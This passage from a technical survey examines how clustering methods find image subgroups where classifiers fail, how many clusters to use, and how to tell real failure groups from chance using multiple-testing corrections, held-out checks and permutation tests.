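In the simplest version, which assumes that clusters are round and equally spread out, a split can outweigh this penalty because it improves the fit in all 2,048 dimensions at once. A split has to reduce the variance by about 3% in a cluster of 200 images, and by about 14% in a cluster of 20. Suppose a single bell-shaped cluster of 200 images is somewhat elongated, with 10% of its variance along one direction. Cutting it in the middle removes 64% of the variance in that direction, or 6.4% of the total, so X-means would split it although there is no second group. X-means therefore seems likely to divide large clusters too much and to leave small ones whole.

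### Splitting finely on purpose

Error subgroups are often small, and rules based on total squared distance tend to miss small groups. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 images contains a distinct group of 20, at a distance of 5 from the rest. Separating it reduces the total squared distance by 20 × 980/1,000 × 5² = 490. If another cluster is a single bell-shaped group of 5,000 images with a variance of 1 along its longest direction, cutting it in half reduces the total by about 3,200. The cut through the large cluster is pointless, but it reduces the k-means objective more than separating the distinct group does. Ward linkage has the same bias. It first makes the merges that increase the total least, so it absorbs the group of 20 well before it joins the halves of the large cluster, and the small group appears only in a fairly fine cut.

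*No Subclass Left Behind* reports that k-means and mixture models often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that these were frequently the rare subclasses on which the network did badly. The paper's method, GEORGE, deliberately uses more clusters than seem necessary. It chooses the number by silhouette score, divides the images further to find small clusters that the first pass missed, and filters out those that appear spurious. The filter matters because with too many clusters, the measured accuracy of the worst one becomes unstable and too low. GEORGE splits each class separately, so a failing group that spans several classes ends up in several clusters.

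HDBSCAN, the algorithm that Alblas and colleagues used, doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It builds a tree by gradually raising the required density of images, so that sparse regions drop out and clusters split. If a group that splits off is smaller than a minimum size, HDBSCAN drops its images from the cluster instead of making them a new one. It then keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities and leaves the other images unassigned.

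Alblas and colleagues set HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to 5. HDBSCAN left 469 dog pictures unassigned, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 91%, so it misclassified about 42. The nine clusters together contain about as many mistakes, so about half of the classifier's mistakes were outside every cluster, where a search for low-accuracy clusters can't find them. Ward linkage doesn't have this problem because it assigns every image to a cluster at every cut.

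The most recent proposal for choosing the number of groups comes from Konforti and colleagues, whose method, CB-SLICE, groups mistakes by predicted concepts. They increase the number of groups until the loss, which measures how badly the groups fit the data, stops falling noticeably. They tested this on a network that predicts the sum of two handwritten digits in a picture, after altering the training data to create two groups of images on which it would often fail. The loss levelled off at about 5 to 10 groups, and the match with the two known groups stopped improving in the same range.

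The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the rule still depends on finding an elbow in a curve. For most of the rival methods, Konforti and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose the number of groups, from 2 to 20. This might have put those methods at a disadvantage if the score favoured a few broad groups over small ones where the classifier often fails.

### Stopping when accuracy is low enough

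Wang and colleagues argue that users rarely know how many clusters they want, but can say what would count as a problem. In InfEmbed-Rule, the user sets an accuracy threshold A, a minimum size S and a branching factor B. Starting with the whole test set, the method applies these steps to each cluster:

1. If the accuracy is at most A and the cluster has at least S images, report it and stop.
2. If the cluster has fewer than S images, discard it.
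3. Otherwise, split it into B clusters with k-means and apply the same steps to each.

In practice, the number of levels also has a limit. Wang and colleagues used B = 3 and found that B = 2 made no real difference. They kept B small so that the method would not split a large, inaccurate cluster before checking it.

InfEmbed-Rule was tested on X-rays of hands, with a network that sorted patients into five age groups. The researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training images of one age group, so that the network could learn to recognise the mark instead of the bones. The test images had no mark. With A = 40% and S = 25, the rule found two groups for each kind of mark, and the worse one consisted of images from the altered age group. The test was fairly easy, because listing the accuracy for each age group would probably have exposed the same failure.

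#### How large was the ImageNet test?

InfEmbed-Rule used the same settings to find the 25 ImageNet groups described earlier, but the paper is inconsistent about how many images the method searched. The main text gives 5,000, but the appendix describes 1,000 classes with 50 images each, or 50,000 in total.

The test set must have had 50,000 images, the usual size of ImageNet's validation set, because a set of 5,000 would include only five sidewinders, too few to dominate their group of at least 25. The shares given earlier were therefore ten times too high. The groups' 954 images are 1.9% of the test set, not 19%, and their 621 mistakes are about 4% of all the network's mistakes, not 40%.

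The reported groups left out 96% of the mistakes. Many of these may have no common cause, but the settings also excluded a lot. A minimum of 25 is half of an ImageNet class, so a failing group within a single class could qualify only if it made up at least half the class. Most of the groups that Wang and colleagues describe are confusions between whole classes, such as breastplates classified as cuirasses, borzois and collies classified as border collies, and wedding gowns classified as grooms. One group came from two classes that both refer to a maillot, a kind of swimsuit. A developer would find some of these in an ordinary table of accuracy by class, although the table would not link borzois with collies. Finding "sidewinders on sand" or "collies seen from behind" would require a smaller S or more images per class.

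#### Stopping too early

InfEmbed-Rule can report images that fail for different reasons as one group. Suppose a cluster contains 50 night photographs, which the classifier labels with 30% accuracy, and 50 photographs with rain on the lens, which it labels with 40% accuracy. The cluster's accuracy is 35%, which is low enough that the method reports it without separating the night photographs from the rain photographs.

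In the extreme case, a classifier does badly everywhere. In Alblas and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy on the distorted dog pictures was only 38%, so InfEmbed-Rule with A at 40% would stop at the first step and report the entire test set as one group, with all five kinds of distortion in it. Setting A relative to the overall accuracy, as UDIS does, avoids this. To get smaller groups, a developer can split each reported cluster once more and see whether the parts look different.

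#### Splitting a group out of existence

The opposite failure occurs when a split cuts through a small group. For example, suppose a cluster has 45 images, all with the same problem, and the classifier got 19 of them right. Its accuracy is 42%, slightly above A, so InfEmbed-Rule splits it. If the parts have 22 and 23 images, both are below S, and the method discards them even if one has an accuracy of 20%. If the classifier had made one more mistake, the accuracy would have been exactly 40% and the method would have reported the whole cluster.

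The method can also miss a failing group by splitting it while it is still part of a larger, accurate cluster. K-means may divide a group of 40 images between two branches, 20 in each. Even if later splits isolate both halves perfectly, each is too small to report. With B = 3, a group of 72 can be missed in the same way if it is split into three parts of 24. A larger B therefore increases the risk of missing small groups. Running the method several times with different starting centres and values of B would recover some of them, since k-means is unlikely to split the same group every time.

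### Three rules on one tree

The eight clumps from the silhouette example show how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the classifier got the following numbers right out of the 20 images in each clump:

| Clump at | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 100 | 101 | 102.5 | 103.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% | 90% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 95% | 100% |

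Overall accuracy is 118/160, or 73.8%, and the classifier clearly fails on three clumps. HUDD normally clusters only the images the classifier gets wrong, but here all the rules are applied to the same tree of 160 images.

The eight-cluster cut has the highest silhouette score, and all its clusters are within the size limits. The UDIS cut-off is two-thirds of 73.8%, or 49.2%, so UDIS reports the clumps at 100, 3.5 and 101. If the binary search wrongly returns two clusters, their accuracies are 81% and 66%, both above the cut-off, so UDIS reports nothing.

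WICD is 51 for one cluster, 0.76 for two, 0.34 for three and 0.13 for four. The curve drops almost vertically and then stays flat, so the knee point is at two clusters. All three failing clumps are hidden inside these two large clusters.

**Accuracy.** With A = 40%, S = 25 and B = 2, InfEmbed-Rule splits the whole set into its two sides, and each side into two pairs. The pair at 100 and 101 has 40 images and an accuracy of 35%, so the method reports it as one group. The pair at 2.5 and 3.5 has an accuracy of 65%, so the method splits it into two clumps of 20 images. It discards both, including the failing clump at 3.5, because each has fewer than 25 images.

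UDIS does best here, but its result depends on a single image. If the classifier had correctly classified the one image it got wrong at 1, the clumps at 0 and 1 would form an all-correct branch, which UDIS keeps whole. The finest cut that doesn't split a clump would then have seven clusters and a score of 0.93, below the 0.98 for two clusters. UDIS would choose two clusters and report none of the three failing clumps, even though the only change was in a part of the data that was already fine.

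Whether the images at 100 and 101 should count as one group or two depends on why the classifier gets them wrong, which can't be determined from distances and accuracies alone. The tree contains both the combined group and its two halves, so a developer can look at all of them before deciding. It seems better to compute the accuracy of every cluster that has enough images, and to inspect the worst ones at several levels, than to rely on a single cut. This would have found all three failing clumps, though the more clusters a developer checks, the more will look bad by chance.

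## Over-splitting and low accuracy produced by chance

Splitting a tree into very small clusters can scatter images misclassified for the same reason across many clusters. It can also leave clusters so small that a few unrelated mistakes make them look like error subgroups.

### One cause in many clusters

If a cut divides the photographs in the earlier street example into clusters of five without mixing night and day, UDIS would report the clusters with at most three correctly classified images. The classifier is 40% accurate at night, so if its mistakes fall at random among the 100 night photographs, about 18 of the 20 night clusters would be reported, with accuracies from 0% to 60%. A developer who looks at the worst two might conclude that the classifier always fails at night, while one who reads the whole list might think there are 18 separate problems.

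Starting from a low-accuracy cluster, the developer can move up the tree for as long as the accuracy stays low. The night clusters rejoin in a branch of 100 images with an accuracy of 40%. A cluster that has low accuracy only by chance usually has neighbours with ordinary accuracy, so the accuracy rises to an ordinary level after a merge or two. But the same happens to a small group where the classifier does often fail if the images around it are classified accurately, so this check alone isn't enough to dismiss a cluster.

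### How often luck produces a bad cluster

Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate and its mistakes have nothing to do with what the images show. Each image then has an 8% chance of being wrong, and the chance of exactly k mistakes in a cluster of n images is

P(k) = n! / [k! (n − k)!] × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The UDIS accuracy cut-off for this classifier is 61.3%, so a cluster of five images qualifies if the classifier gets two or more wrong. The chance of no mistakes is 65.9% and the chance of exactly one is 28.7%, which leaves a 5.4% chance that the cluster qualifies.

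| Images in the cluster | Mistakes needed | Chance per cluster | Expected false alarms in 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5.4% | 54 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.58% | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.009% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.01 |

Krishnakumar and colleagues' minimum of five images per cluster therefore gives little protection. A thousand clusters of five would use only a quarter of CelebA's test faces.

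The less accurate a classifier is, the larger a cluster must be to rule out chance as a likely cause of its low accuracy. In InfEmbed-Rule's ImageNet search, the network was 69% accurate. If its mistakes had been random, a cluster of 25 images would have had a 0.26% chance of falling at or below the 40% accuracy threshold. The 50,000 images could form 2,000 such clusters, of which about five would qualify by chance. The search reported 25 groups with an average of 38 images, so chance alone probably doesn't explain most of them. The estimate of five may be too low, because influence embeddings use the true labels and can gather unrelated mistakes into one cluster.

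Two clusters with the same accuracy can also provide very different evidence of a real error subgroup. Suppose 2% of clusters are real error subgroups with a true accuracy of 50%, and the rest have a true accuracy of 92%. A cluster with 3 of 5 images classified correctly (60%) then has an 11% chance of being a real error subgroup, while a cluster with 12 of 20 classified correctly (also 60%) has a 97% chance.

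### Why the worst cluster improves when measured again

The lowest measured accuracy among many clusters is partly due to chance. Suppose 500 clusters of 20 images all have a true accuracy of 92%. There is about an 85% chance that at least one cluster contains six or more mistakes, which gives it a measured accuracy of 70% or less. On new images of the same kind, that cluster's expected accuracy is still 92%.

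Real error subgroups also improve, though less. A group with a true accuracy of 60% is more likely to rank first if it happens to score 50% than 70%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, found a large drop of this kind with a language model. They compared its error rates on questions with and without various properties, such as a high density of names and similar phrases. For that property, the rates differed by 36 percentage points on the questions used for the search and 5 points on held-out questions. They note that the drop is consistent with selection having exaggerated the first figure, but doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

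### Confidence intervals and many comparisons

A confidence interval shows how imprecise a cluster's accuracy is. For three correct images out of five, the exact 95% interval runs from 15% to 95%, which includes the overall accuracy of 92%. For 15 out of 25, it runs from 39% to 79%, which excludes it. These intervals are reliable for a cluster chosen in advance, but they make the low accuracy of the worst of 1,000 clusters look more meaningful than it is.

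The problem grows quickly with the number of tests. If each of m independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵐ.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the results for 20 tests (over 64%) and 100 tests (over 99%).

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 clusters, a cluster is flagged only if chance would produce a result at least as bad less than 0.005% of the time. For the 92% accurate classifier, a cluster of 25 images must contain at least ten mistakes to be flagged, and a cluster of five must be entirely misclassified. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, below 5%.

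Developers who can accept a few false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported clusters. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with each cluster's p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the mistakes were random. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

r-th smallest p-value ≤ q × r / L,

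where q is the false discovery rate the developer will accept. It then reports the first r clusters. With 1,000 clusters and q at 10%, the limit for r = 30 is 0.003. If the 30th p-value is 0.002 and no later one meets its own limit, the procedure reports 30 clusters, of which about three or fewer should be false alarms on average.

This guarantee depends on how the p-values are related, and clusters from several levels of one tree share images. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) use a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, that works for any relationship between the tests. They searched tables of data, such as census records, for groups on which a classifier did badly. When they ranked groups by AUC alone, the five worst groups in each of four large datasets averaged 22 to 27 records, close to the minimum of 20. Only one of these 20 groups was statistically significant.

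### Checking clusters on held-out images

Held-out images give a more direct check. After building the clusters, the developer computes each cluster's mean embedding, assigns every held-out image to the nearest mean, and measures each cluster's accuracy on these new images. The assignment doesn't use the held-out labels, so a cluster whose accuracy was low only by chance will, on average, have ordinary accuracy on the held-out images.

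A small cluster's accuracy can still fall below the cut-off by chance in both the first set and the held-out set. If the two sets are the same size, each cluster of five receives about five new images, and about three of the 54 false alarms would fall below the cut-off again. A group where the classifier really does fail often can also land on either side of the cut-off by chance, so the number of held-out images in each cluster matters as much as the accuracy.

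Assigning images to the cluster with the nearest mean can distort small clusters. Suppose a tight group of 20 images lies near the edge of a broad cluster of 1,000. The boundary is halfway between the two means, so many images from the broad cluster may end up in the small one and hide its low accuracy. Assigning each held-out image to the cluster that most of its nearest neighbours belong to should reduce this problem.

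The held-out images also must not be near-copies of the images used to find the clusters. In the earlier test on military vehicles, the images came from three videos. If the classifier gets one frame wrong, it will probably get the next frame wrong too, so 25 mistakes might be a single failure seen 25 times. Putting frames from the same video in both sets would make that failure look confirmed, so the developer should keep each video entirely in one set.

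Repantis and colleagues also warn against using the held-out errors to adjust the candidates or thresholds. A developer who keeps changing the cut until a cluster passes is again selecting for low accuracy produced by chance, this time on the held-out images.

### A permutation test for the worst cluster

Setting images aside makes rare groups even smaller. A permutation test avoids this by using all the images both to build the clusters and to test them. It estimates how bad the worst cluster would look if the same number of mistakes fell on images at random:

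1. Score every cluster by how surprising its number of mistakes is, and note the most extreme score.
2. Shuffle the record of right and wrong answers among the images, keeping the embeddings and the tree fixed.
3. Score the clusters again and record the most extreme score.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times, and count how often the recorded score is at least as extreme as the real one.

The p-value is

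(1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (B + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffles produce a score at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%.

Raw accuracy is a poor score when clusters differ in size. Among 1,000 clusters of five, at least one has an accuracy of 40% or lower in about 99% of shuffles. A cluster of 100 images with an accuracy of 50% would then look ordinary, even though chance would practically never produce it. A better score is the probability that a random set of the same size contains at least as many mistakes. If E of the N test images are mistakes, the chance that n randomly chosen images include exactly k of them is

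C(E, k) × C(N − E, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up for k and every larger number gives the score, and smaller values are more extreme.

The test is valid because, if the mistakes are unrelated to the embeddings, every way of distributing them among the images is equally likely. The tree stays the same in every shuffle, so the real record of mistakes is like one more shuffle and has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the most extreme 5%. Overlap between clusters doesn't invalidate the test, because every shuffle uses the same clusters. Repantis and colleagues used a test of this kind with 499,999 shuffles. They caution that it is guaranteed to protect against false alarms only when no pattern is real. If some patterns are real, protecting against false alarms among the others requires further assumptions.

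A cluster's low accuracy can also be statistically significant just because the cluster contains mostly one class that the classifier often gets wrong. If a classifier is 99% accurate on dogs and 80% accurate on cats, a large cluster of cats will look unusually inaccurate. Shuffling the record of correct and incorrect predictions separately within each class accounts for this difference, and shuffling whole videos instead of frames accounts for repeated images.

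### When the clusters depend on the mistakes

Keeping the clusters fixed during the shuffles is wrong if the method used the classifier's mistakes to form them. For example, if a method put every mistake in one cluster and every correct answer in another, the first cluster's accuracy would be 0%. After a shuffle it would be about 92%, so the test would give a tiny p-value even if the mistakes were random.

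A Ward tree built from test images' penultimate-layer embeddings avoids this problem because neither the embeddings nor the merges use the test labels. The UDIS cut uses them, however, because it keeps a branch whole when all its images are classified correctly. The program therefore has to find those branches again and repeat the search for the best cut after each shuffle. Skipping the cut and testing every cluster above some minimum size is simpler.

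InfEmbed-Rule is harder to test. Rerunning its splits after each shuffle isn't enough, because the influence embeddings would still reflect the original mistakes. Held-out images don't solve this, since their influence embeddings also depend on their labels. As with Domino, the developer has to check all new images that fit a description of the group.

HUDD and CB-SLICE cluster only misclassified images, so shuffling the correct and incorrect labels among those images changes nothing. Before a shuffling test could be useful, a developer would have to find correctly classified images that resemble each cluster.

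### Testing whether a split reflects real structure

The tests so far concern accuracy. A different set of tests checks whether the embeddings in two clusters form separate groups at all.

Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, compare each split of a tree with what would happen if all the points below it came from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) group. One of their measures is

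(S₁ + S₂) / S,

where S₁ and S₂ are the total squared distances of points from their own cluster's mean, and S is the total squared distance from the overall mean. A low value means that splitting makes the clusters much tighter. They fit a Gaussian to the points, generate many artificial datasets from it, and cluster each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a lower value than the real data.

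They start at the top of the tree and continue below a split only if it is significant. For a branch with n of the N points, the p-value has to be below

0.05 × (n − 1) / (N − 1),

which keeps the chance of any false split at or below 5%. On gene data from 300 tumours of three types, only the top two splits were significant, and the three resulting clusters matched the tumour types except for nine samples. The rule is much stricter for small branches. With 10,000 images, a branch of 25 needs a p-value below 0.00012. Image embeddings also may not be Gaussian, in which case a significant result could reflect the lopsided shape of one group instead of two groups.

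The same top-down scheme could work for accuracy, with a permutation test at each branch for whether the classifier's mistakes are unevenly spread within it. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) uses the scheme for groups of variables and treats the tree as fixed. Treating the tree as fixed is reasonable here if it was built without using the mistakes.

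An ordinary test for a difference between the mean embeddings of two clusters almost always gives a significant result, because clustering algorithms output distinct clusters even for a single population, as *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) points out. Suppose 200 numbers come from one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an algorithm splits them in the middle. The means of the two halves differ by about 1.6. An ordinary test would use a standard error of 0.14, so it would treat this difference as 11 standard errors.

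Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, correct for this by comparing the result only with datasets that would have produced the same two clusters. Their method moves the clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their means, and finds the distances at which the algorithm still produces them. In one example the means are 4 apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The p-value is then

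P(D ≥ 4) / P(D ≥ 2.8),

where D is the distance that noise alone would produce between the means of two groups of those sizes.

The ordinary test for a difference between cluster means is invalid even on held-out data. Assigning new images to clusters by their embeddings separates those embeddings again, so their means differ even if there is only one population. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem because the assignment uses the embeddings, while the check uses whether the classifier labeled each image correctly.

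A newer method by Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, adds a little randomness to the merges. It usually joins close clusters, but chooses each merge with a probability proportional to

exp(−d / τ),

where d is the distance between the clusters and τ sets the amount of randomness. Knowing these probabilities makes it possible to calculate a valid p-value for every merge, with any linkage. In simulations the test detected real differences more often than earlier methods of this kind, including that of Gao and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also use the p-values to choose the number of clusters, with a limit on the chance of choosing too many. That directly addresses over-splitting, although different runs can give different trees, and the guarantee assumes Gaussian data with equal noise in every dimension.

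The accuracy tests seem more useful than the tests of structure for finding error subgroups. A split between indoor and outdoor photographs can be real even though the classifier does equally well on both. If photographs darken gradually from noon to midnight, there may be no gap between clusters, but the classifier could still fail on the darkest ones.

Neither the held-out check nor the permutation test shows whether a cluster is coherent. The earlier cluster of faces with nearly tied scores could pass both, although its mistakes have several causes.

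### The cost of ignoring small groups

CB-SLICE reduces the priority of small groups without removing them. Its ranking score is

(1 − exp(−N / τ)) × ½ × [A + (1 + C) / 2].

A is the measure of agreement on the wrong class described earlier, and C is the average cosine similarity between the images and the group's centre, from −1 to 1. N is the group's size, with images that only partly belong counted as fractions, and τ controls the penalty for small groups. With τ at 10, the first factor is 0.39 for a group of five, 0.86 for 20 and 0.99 for 50. A group of five with perfect agreement and compactness would therefore score 0.39, less than the 0.43 for a group of 20 that would have scored 0.5 without the penalty.

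This is a sensible way to order a list, but the penalty doesn't measure how likely a group's low accuracy is to occur by chance, because it doesn't account for the classifier's error rate or the number of groups the method examined.

A strict minimum size can hide severe failures. In the handwritten-digit test by Konforti and colleagues, only 25 of the 3,775 validation pictures showed two 2s, and all three networks they trained misclassified all 25. A minimum of 30 images would have excluded this group. The CB-SLICE penalty would reduce the group's score by only 8% with τ = 10, but by 78% with τ = 100.

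Tests based on the number of mistakes handle such cases better than a size limit. For a 92% accurate classifier and 1,000 clusters, even a cluster of four images passes the Bonferroni correction if all four are misclassified, provided they aren't near-copies of each other. The tests are most likely to miss rare groups with moderately low accuracy. A group with a true accuracy of 60% needs about 35 images to have an 80% chance of passing.

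Repantis and colleagues used simulated audits of 115 to 160 questions to measure how often their procedure misses real patterns. The procedure confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. For it to confirm a difference 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 36 to 47 points. They therefore don't interpret the lack of confirmed patterns on two public benchmarks as evidence that the model's errors are random. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (2025) similarly suggests that firm conclusions about subgroups may require limiting missed effects as well as false alarms.

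Favouring larger groups can sometimes make a small failure easier to find. Siegl and colleagues reversed a classifier's scores for 54 records, then searched for that group. Ranking by AUC alone did not place it among the ten worst groups, but their full method, which also weighs group size and class balance, ranked it first. However, on datasets with fewer than 2,500 records to search, their significance test discarded almost every group.

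How strict to be depends on what the developer will do with the result. Checking 54 false alarms of five images each means looking at 270 photographs, which may be worthwhile if a missed failure could injure someone. Telling users that the classifier fails on a particular kind of image requires stronger evidence.

For a small cluster with suspiciously low accuracy, the best next step is often to collect more images like it. On 20 new images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92% would make five or more mistakes only 1.8% of the time, compared with 95% of the time if its true accuracy were 60%.

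## How well the clusters match real causes of error

Even when a classifier does badly on a cluster, the errors there can have several causes. To check for this, researchers either inspect the clusters by eye or use images whose causes of error they already know, because they generated the images with a simulator or planted the errors themselves.

### UDIS on faces and everyday scenes

Krishnakumar and colleagues judged the UDIS clusters by eye. On the ordinary smile detector, UDIS found the cluster with objects above the head, and another in which the heatmaps were brightest around the collarbone. UDIS also shows the nearest high-accuracy cluster for comparison. For the first cluster, this neighbour contained photographs with a similar object, but their heatmaps were brightest at the mouth, so the object can't be the whole cause of the errors.

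In a second test, they planted a cause of error by changing the mix of training images so that black-haired people smiled more often than usual and everyone else less often. The network trained on these images was 93% accurate, about the same as the ordinary one. In its worst clusters, the heatmaps highlighted the area around the hair. UDIS also found a cluster of people wearing hats, which fits the planted link between black hair and smiling because someone in a hat usually lacks the "black hair" label.

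The result is encouraging, but heatmaps for the ordinary detector's failing cluster were already bright just above the head, so a highlight near the hair isn't specific to the planted link. Counting errors by hair color would give stronger evidence. A network that has learned the link should call black-haired people "smiling" too often and others too rarely, and CelebA's hair labels would show whether the mistakes in each cluster follow this pattern. The paper gives examples instead of these counts, and one planted link isn't enough to estimate how often the method finds such links.

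The third test used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories, and produced the cluster described earlier, in which the network wrongly reported cups in images of screens. Krishnakumar and colleagues think the network learned that cups often stand next to screens. But UDIS clustered only images in which the network reported a cup. If 1,000 test images showed a screen and no cup, and the network wrongly reported a cup in 30 of them, those 30 could form a cluster with 0% accuracy even though the network was right about 97% of such images. The same applies to the cluster with teddy bears.

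Krishnakumar and colleagues note that UDIS finds only spurious correlations that lower test accuracy, so it misses those that raise it. They add that a failing cluster may come from ordinary training or generalisation errors rather than a spurious correlation, and they leave it to developers to investigate the cause.

### HUDD and the simulator's settings

Fahmy and colleagues ran HUDD on the six networks in the earlier table of cluster counts. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would inspect between 1.5% (gaze) and 22.8% (landmarks) of the misclassified images. The team checked the clusters' content using the four networks they had trained on simulated faces, because the simulators record settings such as head angle for every image.

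They first measured whether the images in a cluster had similar settings. For a setting p and a cluster C,

reduction = 1 − (variance of p in C) / (variance of p among all misclassified images).

Every gaze and head-pose cluster had a reduction of at least half in at least one setting, as did 96% of the landmark clusters and 57% of the closed-eye clusters.

The landmark figure could be partly due to chance, because the clusters average only 22 images and there were 54 coordinates to check. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, a random group of 22 images would show a halved variance in any given coordinate about 3% of the time, but in at least one of the 54 about 80% of the time. Neighbouring landmarks move together, so the real probability is below 80%. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the gaze clusters, which average 336 images.

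In a second check, Fahmy and colleagues tested whether the shared setting was a plausible cause of error. They listed values at which they expected mistakes, such as a gaze angle on the border between two directions. A cluster passed if the variance of a listed setting fell by at least half and the cluster's average was close to a listed value. For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters passed (the total is given as 16 elsewhere in the paper). For closed eyes, 8 of 14 passed, and for head pose, 15 of 17. They couldn't draw up such a list for facial landmarks.

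The standard for "close" is generous. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average angle counts as close if it is within a quarter of that distance of a border, so half of all possible angles qualify. A gaze classifier also makes many of its mistakes near the borders. Sorting the mistakes by true and predicted direction alone would group images from the same border, so the test doesn't show how much the relevance maps or the cluster tree add.

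Some of the clusters that failed the check may reflect causes of error that nobody had listed beforehand. Two head-pose clusters contained faces with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked, and some closed-eye clusters contained thin, almond-shaped eyes. The evidence for these causes is weaker because it comes from looking at the clusters after they had failed.

This kind of test measures how many clusters have a plausible cause, but it can't count the causes that have no cluster, because nobody has a complete list of what causes a network's errors.

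### Ninety-nine pipelines and planted faults

Attaoui and colleagues, a team that includes several of HUDD's developers, avoided this problem in their comparison of 99 pipelines by planting the causes of error. They altered images that a network had classified correctly so that the network got them wrong. The nine alterations were a mask, a hand over the face, sunglasses, eyeglasses, noise, blur, darkness, a shrunken picture with a black border, and an unfamiliar object on a car seat. Not every alteration suited every network, so the six networks had 29 planted causes in total. The networks' tasks ranged from gaze detection to predicting a car's steering angle, and two of the six processed real photographs. Each test set also included some unaltered images that the network had got wrong.

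Each pipeline combined an embedding, a way of reducing its dimensions (or none) and a clustering algorithm. The purity of a cluster is

purity = (images with the cluster's most common planted cause) / (all images in the cluster).

Coverage is the share of planted causes for which at least one cluster consists of 90% or more images with that cause.

Attaoui and colleagues recommend a pipeline that computes embeddings with VGG-16, reduces them to two dimensions with UMAP and clusters them with DBSCAN. DBSCAN counts how many neighbours each image has within a fixed distance, joins the images in dense regions into clusters, and leaves isolated images out. This pipeline had an average purity of 94.3% and a coverage of 96.7%. Using ResNet-50 for the embeddings gave a higher purity (94.9%), and using Inception-V3 gave a higher coverage (100%), but they preferred VGG-16 because it did best overall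 when some causes were rare.

HUDD's relevance maps did much worse, with a best result of 63.1% purity and 76.7% coverage, also using UMAP and DBSCAN. With k-means and no dimensionality reduction, they covered only 7.5% of the causes. Every network's planted causes included noise, blur, darkness and shrinking, the four that relevance maps capture poorly. The study replaced HUDD's Ward tree with other clustering algorithms, so it didn't test HUDD as a whole.

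#### Small clusters make high scores easier

Coverage means little without purity. The gaze network's test set had 80 images for each of four alterations, such as blurring, plus 80 natural mistakes. If someone paired these 400 images at random, each alteration would have about eight pairs in which both images had been altered that way. Every cause would therefore almost certainly count as covered, giving 100% coverage, but the average purity would be only about 58%.

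The recommended pipeline achieves far higher purity than that, but its clusters are small. They contain between 2 and 76 images, and three-quarters have at most 13. The pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause. For head pose alone, it produced 77 clusters for eight causes. The pipeline clearly splits causes into too many clusters, although a developer who sees six clusters of blurred images can easily recognise the repetition.

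K-means on the unreduced VGG-16 embeddings had almost the same purity, 93.2%, and produced only 19 clusters, but those clusters covered just 17 of the 29 causes. A safety engineer is probably better off reading 174 clusters than missing 12 causes.

#### Rare causes

In the main comparison, every cause had the same number of images. Attaoui and colleagues then built 60 new test sets in which the numbers varied at random, and called a cause rare if its share of the images was below the median of 18%. They ran eight of the best pipelines on these sets, including the following:

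| Pipeline | Coverage of common causes | Coverage of rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 86% | 66% |
| VGG-16, no reduction, k-means | 86% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, k-means | 77% | 34% |

DBSCAN did better than k-means on rare causes because it can find a small cluster if its images are close enough together, while k-means tends to make clusters of similar size.

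Every pipeline had difficulty with causes that had a share below 5%, and real error subgroups can be much smaller. The ImageNet groups that InfEmbed-Rule found contain an average of 25 mistakes each, or 0.2% of the roughly 15,500 mistakes in total.

### From planted to natural failures

Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on natural mistakes, using the simulated gaze, closed-eye and head-pose images. As in the HUDD study, they presumed that a simulator setting caused a mistake if it was close to a value where they expected trouble. The recommended pipeline covered all the presumed causes with a purity of 87%. The pipeline that combined HUDD's relevance maps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity, 92%, and a coverage of 91%.

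Relevance maps may be better suited to natural failures than the planted faults suggest. An eye whose gaze is slightly over a border looks normal, but the problem may still show in the neurons that led to the wrong answer. It is unclear how much better the maps did, because the paper's figures conflict. For planted faults on these three networks, the detailed results give the maps an average purity of about 66%, while a summary lists 99%.

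The purity figures for natural failures should also be compared with the purity of random clusters. Of the 283 closed-eye images in this test, 279 counted as showing an "unrealistic" eye, so almost any cluster of them would be about 99% pure. The most common cause accounted for 431 of the 865 head-pose images and 795 of the 4,937 gaze images. Large random clusters would therefore have an average purity of about 55% over the three networks. The recommended pipeline is well above that, but the pipelines that combined UMAP and DBSCAN with encoders trained further on the task had a purity between 52% and 55%, even though they covered up to 95% of the presumed causes.

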